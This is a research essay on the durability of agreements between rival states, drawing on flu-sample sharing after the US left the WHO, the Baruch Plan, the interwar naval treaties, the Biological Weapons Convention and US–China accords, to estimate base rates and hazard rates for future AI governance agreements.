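The United States' withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists the WHO's "mishandling" of COVID-19 among the reasons, so a dispute over candour helped end a membership dating from 1948. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reported a prediction by the Infectious Diseases Society of America that the country would no longer take part in the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS). A month later, CDC scientists joined the next meeting on flu vaccine strains by video. Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026) reported that the US health department limited their role to technical advice and data. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, said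 the country took part because it has no other way to protect itself.

The exchange of flu samples shrank in 2025. The WHO had paid to ship many of the samples, partly with American money. From February to July, the CDC received 427 samples, 60 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and the number of countries sending them fell by 65 per cent to 12. Michigan Public's *Why next year's flu shot might not be as good* (2025) attributes these figures to Demetre Daskalakis, who resigned from a senior CDC post that August.

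The network as a whole seems to have recovered better than the CDC did. The WHO's Wenqing Zhang said in February 2026 that shipments had dropped in 2025 but that laboratories had shared more viruses. Richer countries had begun paying for their own shipments, which left the WHO's money for poorer ones. Both accounts could be true if laboratories packed more samples into each shipment or sent them to centres other than the CDC. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the WHO had declined to give exact figures in November 2025. The Melbourne centre received 13,817 samples in 2025. *Report on influenza viruses received and tested* (Miller, Diefenbach-Elstob and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 12,180 for 2024. Australian laboratories sent 85 per cent of the 2025 samples, so the rise is weak evidence of greater exchange across borders.

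In late September 2026, WHO experts recommended strains from Missouri and Pennsylvania for the 2027 southern hemisphere flu vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. Those viruses were collected in 2025, so they are weak evidence about sharing since the US left the WHO. The CDC still publishes weekly counts of American flu cases in its *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026), but laboratories need virus samples to test vaccines. The CDC is also losing its own sources abroad. It closed its offices in Angola and South Sudan in October, as CIDRAP's *Some CDC foreign offices shutting their doors* reported.

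American participation in GISRS is the opposite of one of Gray's zombies, because the formal tie has ended but much of the work continues. A forecaster who looked only at membership would have overestimated the break. However, the exit was less than a year ago, and Daniel Jernigan, another former CDC official, warns that the recovery in samples does not mean things are back to normal.

### A pandemic treaty without its central annex

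The WHO's remaining members have tried to extend the bargain over influenza to other diseases. They adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without the United States. It cannot take effect until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the resulting products. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO and would donate at least half of that share.

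Negotiators of the pandemic annex missed their original deadline of May 2026. African governments insist that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits must come together (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Under their proposal, samples and data would always remain with countries or regions. To gain access, a manufacturer would have to accept a data agreement with the country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Another view in the talks is that manufacturers can often obtain genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back".

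*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the draft negotiators discussed in September still left open whether to exclude influenza. After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Members now aim to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The delay has little to do with rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Indonesia's complaint from 2007 is still unresolved for every disease except influenza.

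### Technical networks and incident reports

GISRS suggests that specialists in technical networks, including the one that links AI safety institutes, may keep working together after their governments fall out, provided that each contribution takes little effort, reveals little and improves the contributor's own work. Routine flu samples meet these conditions unusually well. Test results that exposed a rival's most advanced AI capabilities would be more like the H7N9 samples that China withheld. The American exit also shows the value of having several centres and funders, since other laboratories could take samples when fewer reached the CDC.

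Duties to report incidents deserve lower odds, because in Aralsk, SARS and Wuhan, governments that took part in routine health cooperation still concealed or delayed embarrassing news. A rule for AI incidents would work better with a clear reporting threshold, some means of outside detection and a promise from other governments not to use a prompt report as grounds for sanctions. Outside detection may be the hardest of these to arrange. Other countries eventually detect an epidemic when it crosses their borders, but an accident inside an AI laboratory may leave no trace abroad, which makes q small. A successful annual test of the US–China incident channel would therefore be good evidence that the line works, but much weaker evidence that either government would use it to admit a serious mistake.

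## Which agreements between rivals failed, and why?

Rivals have abandoned agreements before signing them, withdrawn after years of compliance, and secretly violated agreements while remaining in them. Forecasters who count only withdrawals from treaties in force miss both the agreements that never took effect and the secret violations.

### The Baruch Plan: controls first or disarmament first?

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a group of consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a government from turning a civilian atomic programme into a bomb programme. In March they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material, so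 that any such plant in national hands would be a clear sign of cheating. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the authority would also have spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have a large head start if the system broke down.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to a new UN commission. Baruch left more of the industry in private hands and added punishments that no great power could veto. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later.

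| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | Set up the authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Dispose of them once controls work | Destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

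Whether controls or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs only after controls were in "effective operation". By then Soviet officials would have revealed their uranium deposits, while the United States could still have halted the process and kept its bombs. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Jervis's advice to split a large exchange into small steps was hard to follow because the two governments held such different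 assets that no first step would have required an equal sacrifice from both.

A better sequence of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers of Stalin's that show some movement on inspection. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But the Wilson Center cautions that this does not mean Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference.

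American support was shallow too. Many officials expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, portrayed Soviet industry as crude, writing that it used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils.

The UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the endorsement worthless. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined" because it faced several obstacles at once, although they note that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Hatz reports a simpler explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues, that Moscow rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

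### The naval treaties and Japan's exit

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleships of five powers by total tonnage. For every 5 tons that the United States and Britain could each keep, Japan could keep 3, and France and Italy 1.75 each. All five also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that its government would settle for 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, so the smaller Japanese fleet could still defend its home waters.

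The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so all the main powers then competed by building more of them. In April 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Their agreement, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

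Some governments built ships that exceeded the treaty limits. Spies could count large ships in a shipyard but could not weigh them, so small excesses were easy to hide. Several Japanese cruisers were heavier than Tokyo declared. Japan also fitted one class with guns small enough to comply with the London treaty, then later replaced them with bigger ones. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put in to Gibraltar for repairs, and the British dockyard could tell that she was well over the 10,000-ton limit. These excesses did not change the balance between the fleets much or cause the treaties to collapse.

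Japanese domestic politics did more damage to the naval treaties. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the limits in the 1930 London Naval Treaty over the objections of the naval general staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and over the next two years the navy's leaders forced out the admirals who had supported the treaties. Japan had meanwhile seized Manchuria, which set it against the United States and made it harder to accept treaties that kept its navy smaller than the American one.

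The balance of power was also about to shift against Japan. Japan had built close to its treaty limits, while the United States had stayed well below its own. In March 1934 Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to the full treaty size. Japanese planners could see that their fleet would soon be weaker relative to the American one even if both sides kept to the treaty. Their position resembled that of the declining state in Fearon's account, which would rather act now than wait.

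Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Finke points out that a member could leave on two years' notice without giving a reason. The exit clause was harsher than most later ones because one member's notice ended the treaty for everybody.

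Japan proposed the same upper limit for every navy. Britain and the United States refused because they had more than one ocean to defend. Japan left the next London conference in January 1936, and a spokesman quoted in the United Press Association's *Naval Policy* blamed the other delegates' "adamant opposition". The Washington treaty expired that December, after just over 13 years in force. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the old limit allowed.

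### A ban on germ weapons that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, has never lost a member. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. The same germs can be used to make vaccines or weapons, so the treaty forbids types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Legality therefore depends largely on intent. The treaty does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

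The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which looked from outside like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Together with the military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969.

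In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Some respected American scientists found that story plausible for years. The West got solid evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. The delay between violation and discovery, k in the repeated game, was about 14 years.

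The dispute continued even after the admission. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories and the visits soon stopped. Finke notes that the United States still accuses Russia of violating the convention. Russia accuses the United States of the same.

Revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded members of the Biological Weapons Convention to negotiate a verification protocol. Talks began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a 218-page compromise text. Under it, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to some of them, and face investigations if another member raised a suspicion. Supporters hoped the protocol would make a cheat less confident of staying hidden, though they did not expect it to prove that anyone was complying. In late July,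 more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part said they would work from Tóth's text.

On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol, even with changes. He argued, in a statement printed in full in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), that biological weapons are harder to police than chemical ones. For economic reasons, only a limited number of plants have the key ingredients for chemical weapons, and these plants are recognisable because the materials are toxic and corrosive. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, possibly tens of thousands. Inspectors would therefore visit a random sample of a nearly random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley said the United States had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically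 possible and concluded that even those would miss too much.

The visits would still have exposed commercial secrets and research on defence against germ weapons. Mahley gave no examples, but that September the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study how it worked. Projects like this were hard to tell from violations, so American officials had their own reason to keep inspectors away.

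How much the United States was to blame is still disputed. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that it was the only country at the talks to oppose the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have made the same decision. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have embraced the protocol. On the last day of a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. In *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*, Brugger quotes a European official who called the move "sabotage".

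Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted to define permitted quantities of germs, which could have provided cover for a weapons programme. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted an expert panel with power to overrule a country that refused to export sensitive equipment. Every decision needed consensus, so any of these governments could block the text. Ward later served as an American ambassador on chemical weapons and is hardly neutral, but the governments did make these demands, and Western governments had no obvious way to meet them.

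Changes of government in the United States affected both the start and the end of the protocol negotiations. The United States blocked formal negotiations in 1991, allowed them after Clinton's election, and stopped them under George W. Bush. Vaynman, in a book about arms control between adversaries, argues that political change at home can make agreements possible because it leaves rivals unsure what to expect from each other. The protocol negotiations show that another change can end that opportunity before negotiators finish.

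### What happened to US–China deals outside AI?

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in 2014, and before the summit it signaled that it was preparing sanctions. The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline on cybercrime.

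Chinese intrusions into computer networks fell, but the decline began in mid-2014, a year before the 2015 cyber accord between the United States and China. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups with suspected links to China. In June 2016 it reported that their successful break-ins had dropped from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. It attributed the decline partly to Xi Jinping's reorganisation of the military and to American pressure. FireEye counted only the intrusions it could see, so some of the drop may reflect better concealment. CrowdStrike, another security company, saw hackers it linked to the Chinese government trying to enter American technology and drug companies within days of the accord.

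The improvement did not last. In October 2017 the two governments reaffirmed the 2015 commitments, but five months later the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese commercial hacking had continued. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, and the next month American prosecutors charged two more alleged Chinese government hackers. China denied the accusations. Neither side ever declared the agreement over. At best, it restrained commercial theft for about two years.

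After Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States, including the maritime talks, and suspended cooperation on climate, drugs, crime and migration. Telephone lines between the two governments still existed, but the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Climate talks resumed within about three months of their suspension. The top military officers did not speak again until December 2023, after Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had agreed to restore contacts, and the maritime talks resumed four months later. China had also suspended military exchanges over arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, and resumed them both times within about a year.

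Nuclear talks between the United States and China had even less time to become routine. The two governments held only one session on arms control, in November 2023, their first in almost five years, before China suspended the talks in July 2024. Yet China gave the United States some advance notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific that September, so warnings continued without the talks, as they had with Russia after 2023.

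The United States and China had renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement roughly every five years until it lapsed in August 2024. That December, they extended it but limited it to basic research, excluding critical and emerging technologies. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of whether they will cooperate on the subjects where they compete most.

In these records, US–China arrangements often stop and start again, which makes hazard rates harder to apply because they treat the end of an agreement as final. A forecaster therefore needs one probability for an interruption and another for recovery.

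### Did the agreements that lasted have the same weaknesses?

A weakness is a useful warning sign only if it is more common in agreements that failed than in ones that lasted, so the table compares the failures with four lasting agreements.

| Case | Cheating hard to detect? | Power shifting? | Strong domestic opposition? | Disrupted by other disputes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed or interrupted** | | | | |
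| Baruch Plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over Europe and Iran |
| Naval treaties | Small excesses only | Yes | Yes | Yes, over Manchuria |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Little | Not visible | Little |
| Verification protocol | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes, over export controls |
| US–China cyber accord | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes, over trade |
| US–China military and nuclear talks | Little to detect | Yes | Unclear | Yes, over Taiwan |
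| **Lasted** | | | | |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly |
| Partial Test Ban | No | Yes | Yes, at first | Little |
| Incidents at Sea | No | Yes | Little | Partly |
| Montreal Protocol | Sometimes slow | Yes | Yes, at first | Little |

Anyone filling in such a table already knows how each case ended, which makes the weaknesses of failed agreements easier to see. With ten cases, changing one or two entries could also alter the pattern.

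The balance of power shifted during four of the six agreements that failed and all four that survived, so a shift is a poor warning sign on its own. This is partly because members are likely to rise or decline in power over an agreement that lasts decades. The naval treaties were especially vulnerable to such shifts because their ratios fixed Japan's navy at a lower rank. The Partial Test Ban didn't rank its members, so the Soviet collapse gave neither side a new reason to leave.

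An agreement can also survive poor detection. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived, and many of its members later gave inspectors wider access. This was possible because nuclear plants are few and easy to spot. The Biological Weapons Convention had no similar remedy because inspectors would have faced the tens of thousands of laboratories Mahley mentioned.

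Domestic opponents also threatened some of the agreements that survived. American military chiefs disliked the test ban, and chemical companies fought limits on CFCs. Governments gave up little to win them over, since the military could keep testing underground and the companies could profit from substitutes. Japan's naval hardliners wanted equality with the United States, which the treaties denied them, so no other concession was likely to satisfy them.

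Disputes over other subjects distinguish the failed agreements from the survivors somewhat better. They disrupted five of the six that failed and, to a lesser degree, two of the four that survived. The Incidents at Sea Agreement survived its worst disputes because captains on both sides needed it whenever their ships met. The nuclear talks that China suspended had no such everyday value. An AI incident line that officials rarely use would be just as easy to suspend the next time the United States and China clash over Taiwan.

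## What base rate do the historical cases give?

Six treaties limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear forces or missile defences, and all six have ended. Their record implies that a similar treaty, once in force, has about a 75 per cent chance of lasting five years and a 56 per cent chance of lasting ten. If planned expiries do not count as failures, the chances rise to 91 and 82 per cent. Other defensible sets of cases give ten-year figures from 30 to more than 90 per cent, so the estimate depends mainly on which cases a forecaster chooses.

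### From treaty dates to a hazard rate

To estimate the hazard rate, the yearly chance that a surviving agreement ends, divide the number of endings by the total number of years for which the agreements were in force:

λ = endings ÷ treaty-years observed.

If the hazard is the same every year, the chance that an agreement survives for t years is

S(t) = e^(−λt),

where e is about 2.718. (Strictly, the chance of ending within one year is 1 − e^(−λ), but at the low rates in this section the difference from λ is negligible.)

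| Treaty | Years in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 5.0 | Expiry |
| ABM Treaty | 29.7 | US withdrawal |
| INF Treaty | 31.2 | US withdrawal |
| START I | 15.0 | Expiry |
| SORT | 7.7 | Replacement by New START |
| New START | 15.0 | Expiry, three years after Russia suspended it |
| **Total** | **103.6** | **6 endings** |

The hazard rate is 6/103.6, or about 0.058 a year. At that rate, the probability of surviving five years is e^(−0.29), or 75 per cent, and the probability of surviving ten years is e^(−0.58), or 56 per cent.

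A constant hazard fits the early years of these treaties badly. None of the six ended before its fifth anniversary, and four (67 per cent) were still in force after ten years, compared with the 56 per cent that a constant hazard predicts. Negotiators usually give a treaty a term of several years, so it cannot expire at the start. However, the constant-hazard formula can also use agreements that have not ended yet, which is an advantage.

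An agreement still in force is a censored case, because we know only its minimum lifespan. The hotline between Washington and Moscow had existed for 63 years by December 2026, so it adds 63 treaty-years and no endings to the base rate calculation. Leaving it out because it hasn't ended would discard one of the most durable agreements on record.

Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* shows how large this mistake can be. Nyarko followed 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, and counted each as ended when it dropped out of the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. Those that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average. But only 20 per cent had ended, and the average agreement, ended or not, had been in force for 15.26 years. Dividing 0.20 by 15.26 gives a hazard of about 1.3 per cent a year. If that hazard is constant, 88 per cent of agreements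 survive ten years and the average lifespan is about 76 years. Thirty years of data are too few to support a 76-year estimate, but 7.3 years is a much worse estimate.

### Should a planned expiry count as a failure?

Nyarko also compared treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, with executive agreements, which do not. Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement had a 15 per cent chance of ending during the period if it was a treaty and a 50 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement, and concluded that treaties are the more reliable commitment. If so, American arrangements with China on AI are less likely to last than a Senate-approved treaty would be, since the incident channel is based only on matching statements. However, the "typical" agreement in this estimate is a defence agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to agreements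 between rivals.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objected that Nyarko had ignored how long each agreement was meant to last. The United States signed many short agreements to sell surplus crops abroad, including four with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, and each new one adjusted the goods and quantities. Steady cooperation looks fragile if each agreement that expires is counted as a breakdown.

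A fixed term can make cooperation possible. In the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries divided the market by quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. All of them could accept a temporary division, and later agreements cut Brazil's share from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The naval treaties raised a similar problem over Japan's ratio, but the parties never found a new one they would all accept.

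Many treaties have fixed terms. Koremenos drew random samples from the treaties registered with the United Nations, and two-thirds of the 146 agreements in an early sample had a finite duration. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) found that just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of economic ones set an end date. A count that treats every ending as a failure therefore mostly measures whether negotiators set an end date.

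Among the six nuclear treaties, only the ABM and INF treaties ended by withdrawal. Counting just those two as failures gives a hazard of 2/103.6, or 1.9 per cent a year, and the higher survival figures of 91 per cent over five years and 82 per cent over ten. This count treats the other four treaties as censored on the day they ended, which assumes that they would have faced the same hazard had they continued. That assumption is reasonable for START I and SORT, which New START replaced, but not for New START itself, which Russia had already suspended and which has no successor. Counting New START as a third failure lowers survival to 87 per cent over five years and 75 per cent over ten. This is the fairest of the three counts for forecasting whether cooperation continues.

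Koremenos would rather judge the whole cooperative effort than any single agreement in it. On that view, limits on long-range nuclear weapons lasted from 1972 to 2026, much longer than any one treaty. But no such limit was legally in force for the 17 years between October 1977 and December 1994.

Counting a treaty as surviving only while it works gives a slightly lower estimate. If the INF Treaty stopped working around 2009, when Russia began violating it, and New START in February 2023, when Russia suspended it, the six treaties worked for a total of about 90 years, with three failures. At that rate, a treaty has an 85 per cent chance of still working after five years and a 72 per cent chance after ten. A stricter forecaster would also count the ABM Treaty as working only until 1983, when the United States found the illegal Soviet radar.

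### Which agreements belong in the class?

Someone forecasting whether the incident channel will survive might add the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement to the six treaties. For rules with many members, a forecaster might use all thirteen Cold War and post-Cold War agreements described earlier, including the Partial Test Ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

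The closest precedent involving the United States and China is their military exchanges, which China suspended in 2008, 2010 and 2022. Since the two countries' 1998 maritime agreement, the exchanges have run for about 25 years, excluding nearly four years of suspension, with at least three interruptions.

| Reference class | Years observed | Endings counted | Hazard per year | 5-year survival | 10-year survival |
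|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six nuclear treaties, every ending | 104 | 6 | 5.8% | 75% | 56% |
| The same six, withdrawals and New START | 104 | 3 | 2.9% | 87% | 75% |
| The same six, withdrawals only | 104 | 2 | 1.9% | 91% | 82% |
| The six plus hotline and Incidents at Sea, every ending | 221 | 6 | 2.7% | 87% | 76% |
| All thirteen agreements, every ending | 431 | 8 | 1.9% | 91% | 83% |
| All thirteen agreements, withdrawals only | 431 | 4 | 0.9% | 95% | 91% |
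| US–China military exchanges, interruptions | 25 | 3 | 12% | 55% | 30% |

The US–China figures are the chances of avoiding any interruption. The exchanges resumed after each interruption, so they were running for about 86 per cent of the period. A dialogue is therefore much more likely to be running on a particular date than to meet every year.

The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement on their own have no endings in a combined 118 years, so the formula gives a hazard of zero, which implies that both will last forever. A statistical rule of thumb for such cases is to divide 3 by the years observed to get a plausible upper limit. That gives a hazard of at most 2.5 per cent a year, or a ten-year survival probability of at least 78 per cent. These figures apply only to formal survival, since nobody outside the two governments can tell whether an idle line would work.

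Six nuclear treaties are too few to give a precise base rate. Even if they were independent draws from a larger population, a 95 per cent confidence interval for their ten-year survival would run from roughly 30 to 80 per cent. Adding the 1974 treaty on the size of underground tests, a debatable case, would also raise the estimate from 56 to 65 per cent. That treaty entered into force in December 1990 and has no announced end.

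### How often do states leave treaties?

Much larger samples exist, but most of the agreements in them restrain rivals less. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) compiles every reliably documented exit from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. There were 1,547 exits, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member.

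In ten of the twelve five-year periods that Helfer compared, exits during the period equalled 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of all ratifications up to that point. This means that a country left a given treaty at a rate of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent a year. That is about a twentieth or less of the rate for the six nuclear treaties, counting every ending.

The gap comes partly from what Helfer counted. The database records exits by individual members, so it doesn't count treaties that expire on schedule. It also omits bilateral agreements, where one party's exit ends the treaty for both, and Helfer notes that exits from those are far more numerous. One party's exit would also end an AI agreement between the United States and China, even if fifty other countries joined, because few members would accept limits that one of the two leading powers had abandoned.

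Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member, but they had also had more time to lose one. Of the 265 concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 per cent had seen at least one exit. A constant chance of a first exit of about 0.26 per cent a year would produce the same share. The figure alone therefore does not show that treaties become more fragile with age, though Helfer suggests that they may have a "shelf life" after which states abandon them as outdated.

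Security agreements do not appear unusually easy to leave. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a study of more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, finds that states left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security treaties. This is likely because governments are careful about which security promises they make.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, finds that only one in six withdrawals from international organisations is followed by the organisation's death. The remaining members can often adapt the institution, though the risk of death grows when several members leave and take much of its funding with them. This suggests that the network of AI safety institutes has better odds of surviving than an arrangement between two governments, because the network could continue without any one member.

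### Exit clauses and the four-month notice

An exit clause can raise the chance that states reach an agreement but lower the chance that it lasts, and a forecaster has to multiply the two probabilities. Helfer argues that states are more willing to join a treaty, and may accept deeper commitments, if they can leave when it turns out badly. But they may then leave as soon as compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners will invest less in an agreement that could end at any time.

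*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) reports that 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 agreements had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The usual notice period is six or twelve months. Most clauses let a state leave without giving reasons, although arms control treaties commonly require an explanation.

Under international law, members by default may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. North Korea tried to quit the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997. The UN replied that the covenant did not permit withdrawal, and in 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under it. North Korea formally remained a member, but that doesn't show how it treated its citizens.

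None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending the agreement as a whole, which he considers a serious gap for AI. Governments that cap the computing power used to train a model will want to know when they may raise the cap. His proposed agreement would run for five years while a new organisation drafted the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

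Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such build so far took around four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. In a sample of 86 agreements, about 28 per cent had a shorter notice period. The ABM Treaty required six months and New START three.

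A member that wanted to race ahead could use the same withdrawal clause. The other members would have only four months' warning, and a country that already had large data centres could start an oversized training run as soon as the notice expired. Finke himself would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Terms like these should change how a forecaster uses the hazard rate. An agreement that took effect in 2027 under Finke's plan would not reach its planned end until 2032. For a question that resolves on 31 December 2031, a forecaster should count only past withdrawals and breakdowns, because including expiries would make the forecast too pessimistic. A forecast for 2035 would depend heavily on the chance of renewal.

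### Do treaties that last achieve anything?

A treaty's survival matters less if the treaty has no effect on its members. A team led by Steven Hoffman spent ten years gathering the quantitative evidence on treaties' effects and published it in 2022. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the impact of a treaty among more than two countries. It converted the studies' results to a common statistical scale and pooled the 82 studies of higher quality.

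*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association.

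Monitoring may mainly help when someone is prepared to punish a violation, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That would reconcile the finding about transparency with theories of arms control, in which better monitoring makes cooperation possible. The pooled studies also leave out two-party treaties such as SALT I and the INF Treaty. Some treaties could have succeeded even if the average effect was too small to detect. For example, CFC production collapsed under the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty.

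Studies that measured change from when a treaty was signed found the largest effects. Those that measured it from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured it from entry into force found none. Hoffman takes this as evidence that negotiating and signing treaties changes behaviour by spreading norms. But governments may sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty doesn't cause the change.

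*Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* describes how hard it is to separate these explanations by observing states, since nobody assigns treaties at random, so some scholars have turned to experiments. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that an agreement survives separately from the chance that it changes how either government acts.

### Famous treaties and forgotten attempts

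Collections of historical cases include too many memorable successes, which makes survival look more likely than it is. Someone who looked only at the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement might conclude that modest arrangements between Washington and Moscow never end. In Saradzhyan's longer list of thirteen, two had been suspended by January 2020 and two more had an unclear status. Between about 69 and 85 per cent were therefore still working, depending on how many of the unclear ones were.

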